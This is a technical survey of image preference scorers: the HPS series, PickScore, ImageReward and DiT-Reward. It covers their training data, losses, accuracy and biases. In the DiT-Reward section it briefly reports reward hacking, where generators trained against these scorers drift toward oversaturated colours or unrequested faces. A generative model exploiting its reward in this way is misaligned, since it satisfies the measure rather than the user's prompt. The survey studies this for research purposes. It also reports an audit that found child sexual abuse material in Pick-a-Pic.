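The original Human Preference Score (HPS) also learned from the choices of people who used image generators. According to Kirstain and colleagues, its developers collected about 25,000 choices, covering about 100,000 images, from Stability AI's Discord channel. For each choice, the user picked one favorite among several images, so the data doesn't show how the others compare with each other.

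For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 people, 50 to label images and 7 to check the work. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and the team hired 61% of them. None had special training in art. The resulting dataset, HPD v2, has 798,090 pairwise choices over 433,760 images. (The paper's abstract says 433,760 pairs, but the detailed counts show that these are single images.)

Each of the 107,515 training prompts has four images, ranked by one annotator. Each ranking gives six pairwise choices, for a total of 645,090. The test set has 400 groups of nine or ten images, and ten people ranked each group. The dataset's images come from nine generators and from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Only four of the generators appear in the training set, so the test also measures how well the scorer handles images from unfamiliar ones.

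Most of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, which Xu and colleagues also used for ImageReward, but Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite them. They had found that 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contain "artstation", the name of an art website, and 15.0% name the artist Greg Rutkowski. Some prompts also combine contradictory styles, such as Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. They told ChatGPT to remove modifiers and describe the main content in one sentence. A long prompt for a painting of Isis became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis."

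The cleaned prompts are easier to judge, and they don't favor generators trained on particular style words. But cleaning also removed some of what users asked for, such as the oil painting in the Isis prompt, so annotators could not penalize images for ignoring those requests. HPSv2 probably learned less about following such requests than it would have from the original prompts.

The annotation guide also required annotators to rank a more attractive, better-drawn image above one that fitted the prompt better. They were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images were similarly appealing. In one example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and the guide ranks a well-drawn cat with elf-like ears instead of horns above a distorted, blurry cat.

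HPSv2 uses the same loss as PickScore, but without ties, so it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss. Training again took 4,000 steps of 128 examples. Wu and colleagues updated only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. Published HPSv2 scores are usually the inner product times 100 and lie in a narrow range. On animation prompts, the average was 23.3 for GLIDE, the weakest of 20 generators, and 28.2 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the strongest. Many later experiments use an updated scorer, HPSv2.1. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports that the developers have not released HPSv2.1's training data.

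### HPSv2's accuracy and the annotators' agreement

HPSv2 agreed with the annotators' ranking on 83.3% of test pairs. The paper's results for each pair of generators imply that this figure counts one combined label per image pair, which appears to come from averaging the ten rankings. The closer human comparison is therefore the 85.0% of the time that a single annotator matched the averaged ranking, rather than the 78.1% of the time that two annotators agreed with each other. The 83.3% may be a little too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on the same test set.

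Accuracy was high partly because many of the pairs were easy. When comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, two annotators agreed 93.1% of the time, and HPSv2's accuracy was 98.8%. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, annotators agreed only 65.2% of the time, and HPSv2's accuracy was 72.0%. A developer who trains a generator or selects among its images is comparing images from the same model, so the lower figure is a better guide to HPSv2's accuracy in those uses.

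A scorer can also judge many of these pairs correctly with little knowledge of the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor reached 76.8% without using the prompt, while CLIP similarity reached 65.1%. Accuracy was still 82.9% when Wu and colleagues trained only the image encoder, compared with 78.4% when they trained only the text encoder. Most of what HPSv2 learned could therefore be stored in the image encoder, although this doesn't show how much of it was independent of the prompt.

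HPSv2's accuracy often falls below the agreement between two annotators when one of the images comes from the generator VQGAN+CLIP. The test set allows 45 pairings of image sources, counting the photographs as a source. HPSv2's accuracy was higher than annotator agreement in all 36 pairings without VQGAN+CLIP, but lower in six of the nine pairings with it. When VQGAN+CLIP was paired with Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, annotators agreed 81.9% of the time, but HPSv2 was right only 70.5% of the time.

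VQGAN+CLIP repeatedly adjusts an image to raise its CLIP similarity to the prompt. A scorer fine-tuned from CLIP may have inherited some of the errors that this process exploits. Wu and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so the evidence is only suggestive. FuseDream, another generator in the test, also optimizes its images against CLIP but shows no such drop, perhaps because it searches a narrower range of images.

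### Whose preference each scorer learned

| Dataset | Who chose | Prompts | Choices |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ImageReward's data | Trained annotators | User prompts from DiffusionDB | 137,000 pairs |
| HPD v1 (for HPS) | Discord users | Discord users' prompts | 25,000 favorites |
| Pick-a-Pic (for PickScore) | App users | Their own prompts | 584,000 pairs |
| HPD v2 (for HPSv2) | Hired annotators | Rewritten DiffusionDB prompts and COCO captions | 798,000 pairs |

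Kirstain and colleagues argue that people who use an image generator are better judges of its images because they care about the result and know what they meant by their prompts. Wu and colleagues reply that anonymous online choices are hard to check for quality or bias. Wu's team can report the age, sex and education of its annotators, but little is known about the people who used Pick-a-Pic.

An app user's choice reflects the person's real intention, but the scorer receives only the part of that intention expressed in the prompt, so some of what determined the choice is noise to the scorer. A hired annotator has the same information as the scorer, apart from errors in machine translation, and follows written rules. This makes the labels more predictable, but they describe what a careful stranger would choose under those rules. HPSv2's higher accuracy on its own test is therefore no evidence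 that it is closer to what users want.

On Pick-a-Pic, HPS was more accurate than ImageReward despite learning from far fewer choices. This would be expected if choices by users of image generators transfer better to other users. But the two scorers also have different backbones, and Kirstain and colleagues did not separate the effect of the backbone from that of the training choices.

### What a single score discards about individual users

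Each of these scorers assigns an image-prompt pair the same score for every user. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a vivid version of some image and 40% prefer a muted one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best shared scorer scores the vivid version higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. It predicts 60% of the choices correctly, and following its gradient makes the image more vivid for everyone, including the 40% who prefer the muted version.

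In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual taste matters in Pick-a-Pic. They took the 631 users with the most preference pairs, set aside 50 pairs from each for testing, and fitted a separate scorer to each user's remaining pairs.

Fitting a whole network to a few dozen choices would overfit, so the users share most of the model. A vision-language model labeled 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, color palette and mood. Bai and colleagues compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions and trained a small network to give each image a vector of 50 scores, $\mathbf{s}(x,y)$. Each user $u$ then has 50 weights $\lambda_u$, and the model predicts

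$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\lambda_u \cdot [\mathbf{s}(x,y_1) - \mathbf{s}(x,y_2)]\big).$$

Each user's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices support a larger one, which helps most for users with little data.

The model predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices with personal weights and 69.5% with one set of weights for everyone, so personal weights removed about a quarter of the errors. Some of the apparent random noise in a shared scorer's errors is therefore consistent disagreement between people. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in all four groups of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training pairs.

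Lasting taste may actually contribute less. The Pick-a-Pic app keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so the same prompt or even the same image can appear in several of a user's pairs. If these pairs were on both sides of the split, the model could have learned about particular prompts as well as the user's general preferences. The 631 users are also unusually active and may not be typical.

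Bai and colleagues then used the personal scorers to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5, adjusting the starting noise along the reward gradient and leaving the generator's weights unchanged. GPT-5.5, given a description of each user's taste based on ten of their choices, picked the personalized images 63.0% of the time. PickScore scored them higher only 47.6% of the time, and the average HPSv2 score did not change. The users never saw the images, but if GPT-5.5's judgments match theirs, the general scorers failed to detect the improvement.

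### PickScore and sexual content

Kirstain and colleagues warned that some sexual content remained in Pick-a-Pic despite their filters and could bias the data. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples of 1,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic and used an object detector to list what the preferred images contained. They found nudity and sexualized images of women and girls, including child sexual abuse material, for non-sexual prompts. The app's filter missed these images because it searched for forbidden phrases in the prompts. After the researchers reported their findings, Kirstain and colleagues took the dataset offline.

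This audit shows that users selected sexual images, but not that they preferred them to non-sexual ones. The researchers kept only the preferred image from each pair, and the rejected image may sometimes have been sexual too. The app also required users to respond before it would show another image for the same prompt, so choosing an image did not necessarily mean that they liked it.

*Bias at the End of the Score*, a later audit by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), tested the gradients directly. It kept three fast generators fixed and used each scorer's gradient to adjust only the starting noise. PickScore increased sexual content more than any other scorer tested. The share of images that a classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The generators' weights never changed, so fine-tuning cannot explain the increase. The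 increase can still depend on the generator, since the gradient passes through it, and the largest was 25 points with one of the three.

The content of Pick-a-Pic is a plausible cause. HPSv2 raised sexual content less in the same audit. It shares PickScore's backbone, and Wu and colleagues trained it in nearly the same way but on different data. They had removed prompts that a classifier rated as unsafe and then applied DALL-E 2's stricter safety filter. Retraining PickScore on a cleaned version of Pick-a-Pic would test this more directly.

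Filtering for sexual content left HPSv2 with other biases. The same audit used prompts that didn't mention race and started from images of people whom a classifier labeled as non-White. After the images were optimized with the HPS scorer, the classifier labeled 89.2% of them as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for the original CLIP. The researchers had searched for unusual starting noises to produce the initial images, so part of the shift may be a return to the generators' normal output. But when they followed the gradient to lower the score instead, the images mostly kept their original classification.

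Developers still train on Pick-a-Pic so that they can compare their results with earlier work. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) used Pick-a-Pic v2 for this reason, but took the prompts for its human evaluation from HPD v2 to avoid showing participants unsafe content.

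## HPSv3 and the visual understanding lost in preference training

HPSv3, released in August 2025, has a much larger backbone than its predecessors and was trained on more than twice as much data as HPSv2. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM with seven billion parameters, on 1.5 million preference pairs. It predicts people's choices better than most earlier scorers. However, later tests suggest that preference training weakens a VLM's ability to tell whether an image matches its prompt.

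Qwen2-VL turns patches of the image into vectors and processes them in the same transformer as the words of the prompt. Its features can therefore depend on how the image and prompt fit together, whereas CLIP compares the two only at the end. A small output network, the head, converts the features into a score. Ma and colleagues resized images to 448 × 448, which gives about four times as many pixels as PickScore receives. They updated all the weights using 48 A800 GPUs, compared with eight A100s for PickScore.

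### Photographs and repeated votes

The accompanying dataset, HPD v3, has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million preference pairs. It adds newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, to those in HPD v2. It also includes about 332,000 images from the commercial generator Midjourney, with the choices its users made on Discord.

Ma and colleagues also added 57,759 photographs to show the scorer images better than generators could produce. They kept the 10% with the highest aesthetic scores in each subject category and had VLMs describe them. Generators then made images from the descriptions, and annotators compared these with one another and with the photographs. The photograph usually fits the description well because the description was based on it. When a photograph is paired with a generated image, realism, beauty and fit to the prompt therefore tend to favor the same image,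 so a scorer could learn to favor a photographic look even when the image doesn't fit the prompt.

To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match between text and image.

Ma and colleagues trained only on the annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. According to their code documentation, confidence depends on the annotators' measured ability, so it differs from the share who agreed. The documentation's sample record has a confidence above 99.99% with a vote of 12 to 7. If such records are common, the scorer was trained to treat many choices as settled even though more than a third of annotators disagreed.

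The final training mixture had 652,000 newly annotated pairs, 250,000 from HPD v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 150,000 from Midjourney.

### A score with a mean and a variance

The Bradley–Terry loss treats each score as exact. HPSv3's head instead outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss treats the score as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. For two particular draws $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability of preferring the first image is still $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Averaging over all possible draws gives

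$$P(1 \succ 2) = \iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1;\mu_1,s_1^2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2;\mu_2,s_2^2)\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

The logistic function depends only on the difference $z = r_1 - r_2$. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$. The double integral therefore reduces to

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_1-\mu_2,\,s_1^2+s_2^2)\,dz,$$

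and the loss is $-\log P$ for the choice people made.

Ma and colleagues took this loss from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which developed it for language models. The integral has no simple formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by drawing $\epsilon$ repeatedly from a standard normal distribution and averaging $\sigma\big(\mu_1-\mu_2+\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}\,\epsilon\big)$. The random numbers do not depend on the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent still works.

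In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a difference of 0.8 gave the higher-scoring image a 0.69 probability of winning. If both standard deviations are 1, the probability falls to about 0.64. This raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.44 if people chose that image, but lowers it from 1.17 to 1.03 if they chose the other. Training therefore reduces the variance on pairs the scorer gets right and increases it on pairs it gets wrong. In this example, the added variance also reduces the gradient on the means from a contradictory label by about a third, which limits the effect of mistaken labels.

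The learned variances are difficult to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, studied a closely related model with

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so preference pairs cannot determine their scale. The logistic function in HPSv3's loss has a fixed width, which removes this exact ambiguity. But a probability of 0.64 can still come from a small difference with no variance or a larger difference with more variance.

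After training, the published code uses only the mean as the score and discards the variance, so a generator trained on HPSv3's gradient gets no penalty for images whose scores are uncertain. Sun and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained a language model. Its responses won up to 54.7% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, against 49.1% when the model was trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer. Without the penalty, their scorer gave about the same result as the ordinary one.

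### The effect of the loss, backbone and data

The new loss had a small effect on HPSv3 too. With the same 7B backbone and training data, Ma and colleagues measured 76.3% accuracy on HPD v3 with the Bradley–Terry loss and 76.9% with the new one. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on ImageReward's test, 0.1 on HPD v2 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic, where the test is small and the standard error is about as large as the gain.

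Changing the backbone mattered much more. CLIP reached only 63.5% on HPD v3 when Ma and colleagues trained it under the same conditions, and the 2B version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. But the 2B model did worse than CLIP on the other three tests, so replacing CLIP with a VLM did not by itself ensure better results.

The larger backbone also helped little without the new data. When Ma and colleagues trained the 7B model on HPD v2 alone, its accuracy on HPD v3 was 66.6%, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2, a CLIP model trained on the same dataset. Most of the improvement came from combining the large VLM with the new data. The CLIP result may understate how much the new data can help a smaller network, because settings chosen for a 7B VLM may not suit CLIP.

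### Accuracy across datasets

The table shows the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report, in percent. Each column is a test set.

| Scorer | HPD v3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, before fine-tuning | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
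| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so scores are best compared within each column. Scorers tend to do best, relative to the others, on data like their own. PickScore leads the other 2023 scorers on Pick-a-Pic by at least 6.7 points, but trails HPSv2 on HPD v2. ImageReward is an exception, scoring slightly below HPSv2 on ImageReward's own test. But the two scorers' training data are similar, with hired annotators and many prompts from DiffusionDB.

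HPSv3 has the highest figure in every column, but its training mixture includes pairs from all four sources. The table therefore does not show that HPSv3 generalizes better to unfamiliar annotators.

To isolate the effect of the training data, Ma and colleagues also trained the same 7B network separately on ImageReward's data, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2. On each dataset's test, the version trained on that dataset did best. On Pick-a-Pic, for example, it reached 70.6%, while the other two versions reached 64.4%.

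These versions, trained on the old labels, were also only about as accurate on their own tests as the much smaller scorers from 2023. The 7B network scored 65.5% on ImageReward's test, compared with 65.1% for ImageReward; 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 70.5% for PickScore; and 82.3% on HPD v2, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2.

Ma and colleagues' figure of 72.8% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic is doubtful. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model with PickScore's official procedure and got 65.1%. The older scorers' figures in Ma and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic column match those Kirstain and colleagues obtained with their tie-adjusted measure, so Ma and colleagues may have used a different measure for HPSv3. At 65.1%, HPSv3 would be well behind PickScore at predicting Pick-a-Pic users' choices, despite training on 350,000 of their pairs.

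People did prefer images selected with HPSv3, choosing them over ImageReward's 87% of the time in a study with 100 images. Ma and colleagues used each scorer to choose among four generators and then to pick the best image in several rounds of refinement. The comparison does not show whether the winning images followed their prompts more closely or just looked better.

### Testing one image with two prompts

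*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, by Su, Wang and colleagues at Stanford University, tests scorers in a way that removes the influence of how attractive an image is. Each test item has one image, a correct description and an incorrect one, and the scorer passes if it gives the image a higher score with the correct description. Any part of the score that depends only on the image is the same for both descriptions and cancels out.

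Su and colleagues built these items from existing tests of visual understanding:

- *Winoground* uses captions that describe the same things in different arrangements.
- *SugarCrepe* adds, replaces or swaps objects or their attributes in a caption.
- *WhatsUp* and part of *CV-Bench* test positions, such as whether one object is above another.
- *CountBench* and another part of CV-Bench test counting.

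The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The average covers all eight tests, including SugarCrepe's additions and replacements.

| Model | Winoground | SugarCrepe swaps | CV-Bench positions | WhatsUp | CV-Bench counting | CountBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 71.9 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 83.9 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
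| PickScore | 54.6 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 83.4 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 89.4 |

The older scorers perform close to chance on Winoground, both position tests, and CV-Bench counting. CLIP's separate encoders can't fully explain this, because ImageReward processes the image and prompt together and does no better on the position tests. ImageReward does handle swapped attributes better than the CLIP-based scorers, though.

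HPSv3 is much better at positions than the four older models, but all four beat it on SugarCrepe's additions and replacements. When the false caption adds an object or attribute, HPSv3 picks the correct caption 79.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% for ImageReward.

Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has had no preference training, whether an image was a good image of the description, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model was right on 83.4% of Winoground, compared with 66.9% for HPSv3. But it predicted only 56.6% of people's choices on ImageReward's test, 10.2 percentage points fewer than HPSv3. An untuned VLM is therefore a poor substitute for a preference scorer, even if it recognizes the contents of images more reliably.

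### A controlled test with a smaller model

Some of the gap between HPSv3 and Qwen2.5-VL could come from Qwen2.5-VL being better than the model HPSv3 was trained from, rather than from preference training. Su and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B in both their paper and their code, and so does *HPSv3++ (2026)*, which introduces a successor. The confusion may have come from Ma and colleagues' Hugging Face page for HPSv3, which lists "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" in its metadata.

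A controlled experiment by Su and colleagues gives better evidence. They added a scoring head to the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained it on about 120,000 of ImageReward's preference pairs. They froze the image encoder and updated only the last nine layers of the language model. Preference accuracy on ImageReward's test rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while the average on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was on WhatsUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%, while the counting results hardly changed.

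They found the same pattern with SmolVLM2, another VLM of similar size, whose visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after preference training.

The experiment also qualifies the earlier evidence about model size, since the choice of model and training settings can evidently matter as much as the number of parameters. The 2B Qwen3-VL nearly matched HPSv3's 66.8% on ImageReward's test, whereas Ma and colleagues got only 57.9% from the 2B Qwen2-VL. SmolVLM2 reached 58.4%.

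Su and colleagues call this loss of visual understanding "catastrophic forgetting", which means that new training overwrites old abilities. But some of those abilities may still exist inside the network. The original VLM answers through its word probabilities, while the trained scorer uses a new head that has learned only from preferences. Early checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones, as we would expect if the head were still learning to use the VLM's features. Whether the abilities were overwritten or are just not used by the head could affect which remedies work, but it matters little for training a generator, because information that does not reach the score cannot affect its gradient.

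### Attempts to preserve visual understanding

Su and colleagues first tried changing the network less, either by using LoRA or by updating only the last four layers. Both preserved slightly more visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy, and neither came close to the original VLM on the visual tests.

They also averaged the weights of the original and trained networks,

$$\phi_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}},$$

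for different values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda=1$, with no averaging at all. Visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two endpoints, and was especially poor when the mixture contained only a little of the trained network. All the mixtures used the trained network's head, which may not have suited features that were mostly the original's.

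Su and colleagues preserved more visual understanding by removing the head and applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the probability of "Yes" for each image. Visual understanding stayed near its original level early in training and well above that of the scorer with a head throughout, but preference accuracy was about two points lower.

Their formula may have contributed to that shortfall. It uses the difference between two probabilities, so the input to the logistic function cannot exceed 1, and the predicted probability of the observed choice cannot exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, even for a pair on which everyone agrees. The loss keeps pushing apart the scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly, which may leave the model less capacity for difficult ones. Using the log-odds of "Yes" would remove this limit, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

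### Preference pairs that share an image

In ordinary preference pairs, the better-looking image is often also the one that fits the prompt, so a scorer can learn to rely on looks. Su and colleagues therefore added pairs with the same structure as their tests, which they call CrossPairs. Each pair has one image $x$, a correct prompt $c_+$ and an incorrect prompt $c_-$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,c_+)-r(x,c_-)\big).$$

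As with the CLIP scorers' inner product, the score splits into a part that depends only on the image and a remainder, $r(x,c)=a(x)+b(x,c)$. The two $a(x)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\big(b(x,c_+)-b(x,c_-)\big).$$

The scorer can reduce this loss only by responding to differences in how well the two prompts describe the image, so giving attractive images higher scores doesn't help.

Su and colleagues built the pairs from existing datasets with known answers, without new images or human labels. They altered the correct descriptions by swapping the attributes of objects, reversing relations such as left and right, and changing counts by one. This produced 37,444 pairs, which they mixed with ImageReward's 119,765.

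The new scorer had the same preference accuracy as the version trained without these pairs, 66.3%, and its visual average rose from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost back to the original VLM's 85.4%. On CV-Bench, it scored 71.7% on counting, up from 60.4% for the original VLM, but only 74.5% on position, compared with 78.9% without the new pairs and 87.3% before preference training.

Presenting the data as pairs contributed to the improvement. When Su and colleagues presented the same datasets as ordinary questions and answers instead, still alongside preference training, the visual average reached 82.2% and preference accuracy 65.2%.

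The visual tests and the new training pairs both hold the image fixed, but a scorer used on a generator has to compare different images for the same prompt. Su and colleagues tested this second kind of comparison with MJ-Bench, in which people judged which of two generated images better matched a prompt. Training on the new pairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%, with gains of 8.9 points on counting and 7.9 on positions.

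### Better counts and positions in generated images

Su and colleagues tested the effect on generators with GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, colors, counts and positions. They report average gains of 4.0% when selecting images and 5.5% when training generators.

The 4.0% is close to the new scorer's average lead, in percentage points, over the seven other scorers when each picked the best of 50 images. Its lead over the strongest competitor was smaller. With the fast generator SD-Turbo, its selections were correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3. With FLUX.1-Schnell, it reached 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the runner-up, the original CLIP. The version trained without same-image pairs was only slightly worse at selection, and in some cases no worse, so most of the advantage over older scorers may come from the backbone and training recipe.

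The new pairs mattered much more in training. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Pick-a-Pic prompts for 50 iterations with DiffusionNFT, a method that uses the scores of sampled images but not the scorer's gradient. With the new scorer, GenEval accuracy rose to 61.5%. With the version trained without same-image pairs, it fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39%. The two scorers were equally accurate on ImageReward's test, so their accuracy there did not predict that one would make the generator worse at following GenEval's prompts.

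Su and colleagues deliberately used settings that made the original generator's images relatively poor, so the gain could be smaller under normal settings. The experiment also doesn't show whether same-image pairs improve the reward gradient, since those pairs teach the scorer how its score should change with the prompt, not with the image.

The trained generators also differed in style. One prompt asked for a two-dimensional vector logo on a white background, but the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. Su and colleagues observed that HPSv3 generally pushed faces towards a photorealistic, conventionally attractive look. The photographs in its training data may have caused this, but Su and colleagues did not test a version trained without them.

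### An image generator as the backbone

DiT-Reward takes its visual knowledge from an image generator. Yang and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about eight billion parameters, into a scorer and trained it on HPSv3's data mixture with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The generator normally works on noisy latents, so the scorer adds a very small amount of noise to an image's latent before processing it with the prompt. It averages the image features at four of the network's 38 layers and passes them to a small head.

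DiT-Reward reached 77.6% on HPD v3 and 85.6% on HPD v2, compared with 76.9% and 85.4% for HPSv3. With the generator's weights frozen and only the head trained, it still reached 72.3% on HPD v3, so the generator already contained much of the information needed to predict these choices. On ImageReward's test, the frozen version reached only 57.5%, compared with 67.0% after full training.

Scoring the latent directly also saves time when the generator being trained uses the same latent space. DiT-Reward takes 54 milliseconds per image this way, compared with 89 for HPSv3. Direct scoring would also avoid backpropagating through the decoder if the generator were trained on the scorer's gradients, but Yang and colleagues used only a policy-gradient method.

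Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained separately with DiT-Reward and HPSv3, and GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated the images from 1 to 10 at regular intervals. GPT-5's overall rating averaged 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the original generator, so it rated the HPSv3 run's images worse on average than the original's. Gemini-3-Flash rated both runs above the original, at 7.02 for DiT-Reward and 6.61 for HPSv3, compared with 6.53.

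DiT-Reward did better than HPSv3 on visual quality, realism and detail. On fit to the prompt, it fell behind HPSv3 later in training, and its average over the whole run was about 0.1 points lower. Reward hacking became visible around step 1,020 with both scorers but took different forms. Training with HPSv3 increased saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colors and shapes, while training with DiT-Reward produced muted colors and faces that the prompt had not asked for. Both scorers had learned from the same mixture of human choices, so Yang and colleagues attribute the different biases to the backbones and their pretraining.

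## How the scorers fare on images from newer generators

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on images made in 2023 or earlier by Stable Diffusion and its contemporaries. Developers still use them to judge and train much stronger generators. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested these scorers on newer images. ImageReward picked the image people preferred 54.0% of the time, barely better than chance.

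### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues at Meta took their text-to-image prompts from five existing benchmarks that test composition, reasoning and text rendering. The images came from FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and six proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, including Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1. In more than half of the pairs, both images came from the same generator.

The team first removed easy pairs. Nine general-purpose VLMs judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the team dropped the pair if at least 90% of these 18 verdicts agreed. For each remaining pair, three professional annotators rated how faithfully each image followed the prompt, its technical quality and any text in it, before giving an overall preference on a seven-point scale. The team discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, and kept 1,000. Annotators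 agreed 95.3% of the time on these pairs.

The general judges saw the two images in each pair together, with task instructions, and both of their verdicts counted. The scorers rated each image separately.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General judge | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | General judge | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | General judge | 60.3% |
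| HPSv3 | Trained scorer | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General judge | 59.4% |
| PickScore | Trained scorer | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | Trained scorer | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | Trained scorer | 54.0% |
| CLIP similarity | No preference training | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General judge | 50.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between HPSv3 and GPT-4o is within sampling error. Noisy labels can't explain the low scores. Annotator agreement of 95.3% implies that each annotator matches the majority about 98% of the time, and correcting for that raises HPSv3 only from 60.2% to about 61%.

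Hu and colleagues suggest that the scorers do badly because their training images came from earlier generators. Model size may also matter, since the judges that clearly beat HPSv3 are much larger. Among models of about its size, HPSv3 does far better than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer VLM that has had no preference training for images. So preference training still helps, but VLMs one generation newer can do as well without it.

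### Why the scorers win on other tests

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran scorers and judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and GenAI-Bench, a 2024 set of about 1,700 pairs from a public voting site. They also made a cleaner subset of GenAI-Bench by having three experts relabel the pairs and keeping those where all three agreed with the original vote.

| Model | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | Cleaner subset |
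|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| PickScore | 57.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| HPSv2 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |

(The 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is identical to the figure that Hu and colleagues published for Gemini 3 Pro, and so is the figure for image editing, so Kan and colleagues may have copied both.)

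On GenAI-Bench, all three scorers beat every general judge except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order reverses on the newer benchmark, mainly because the scorers lose 11 to 14 points. The judges gain 0.5 to 5. The scorers keep their lead on the cleaner subset of GenAI-Bench, so wrong labels don't explain the result there.

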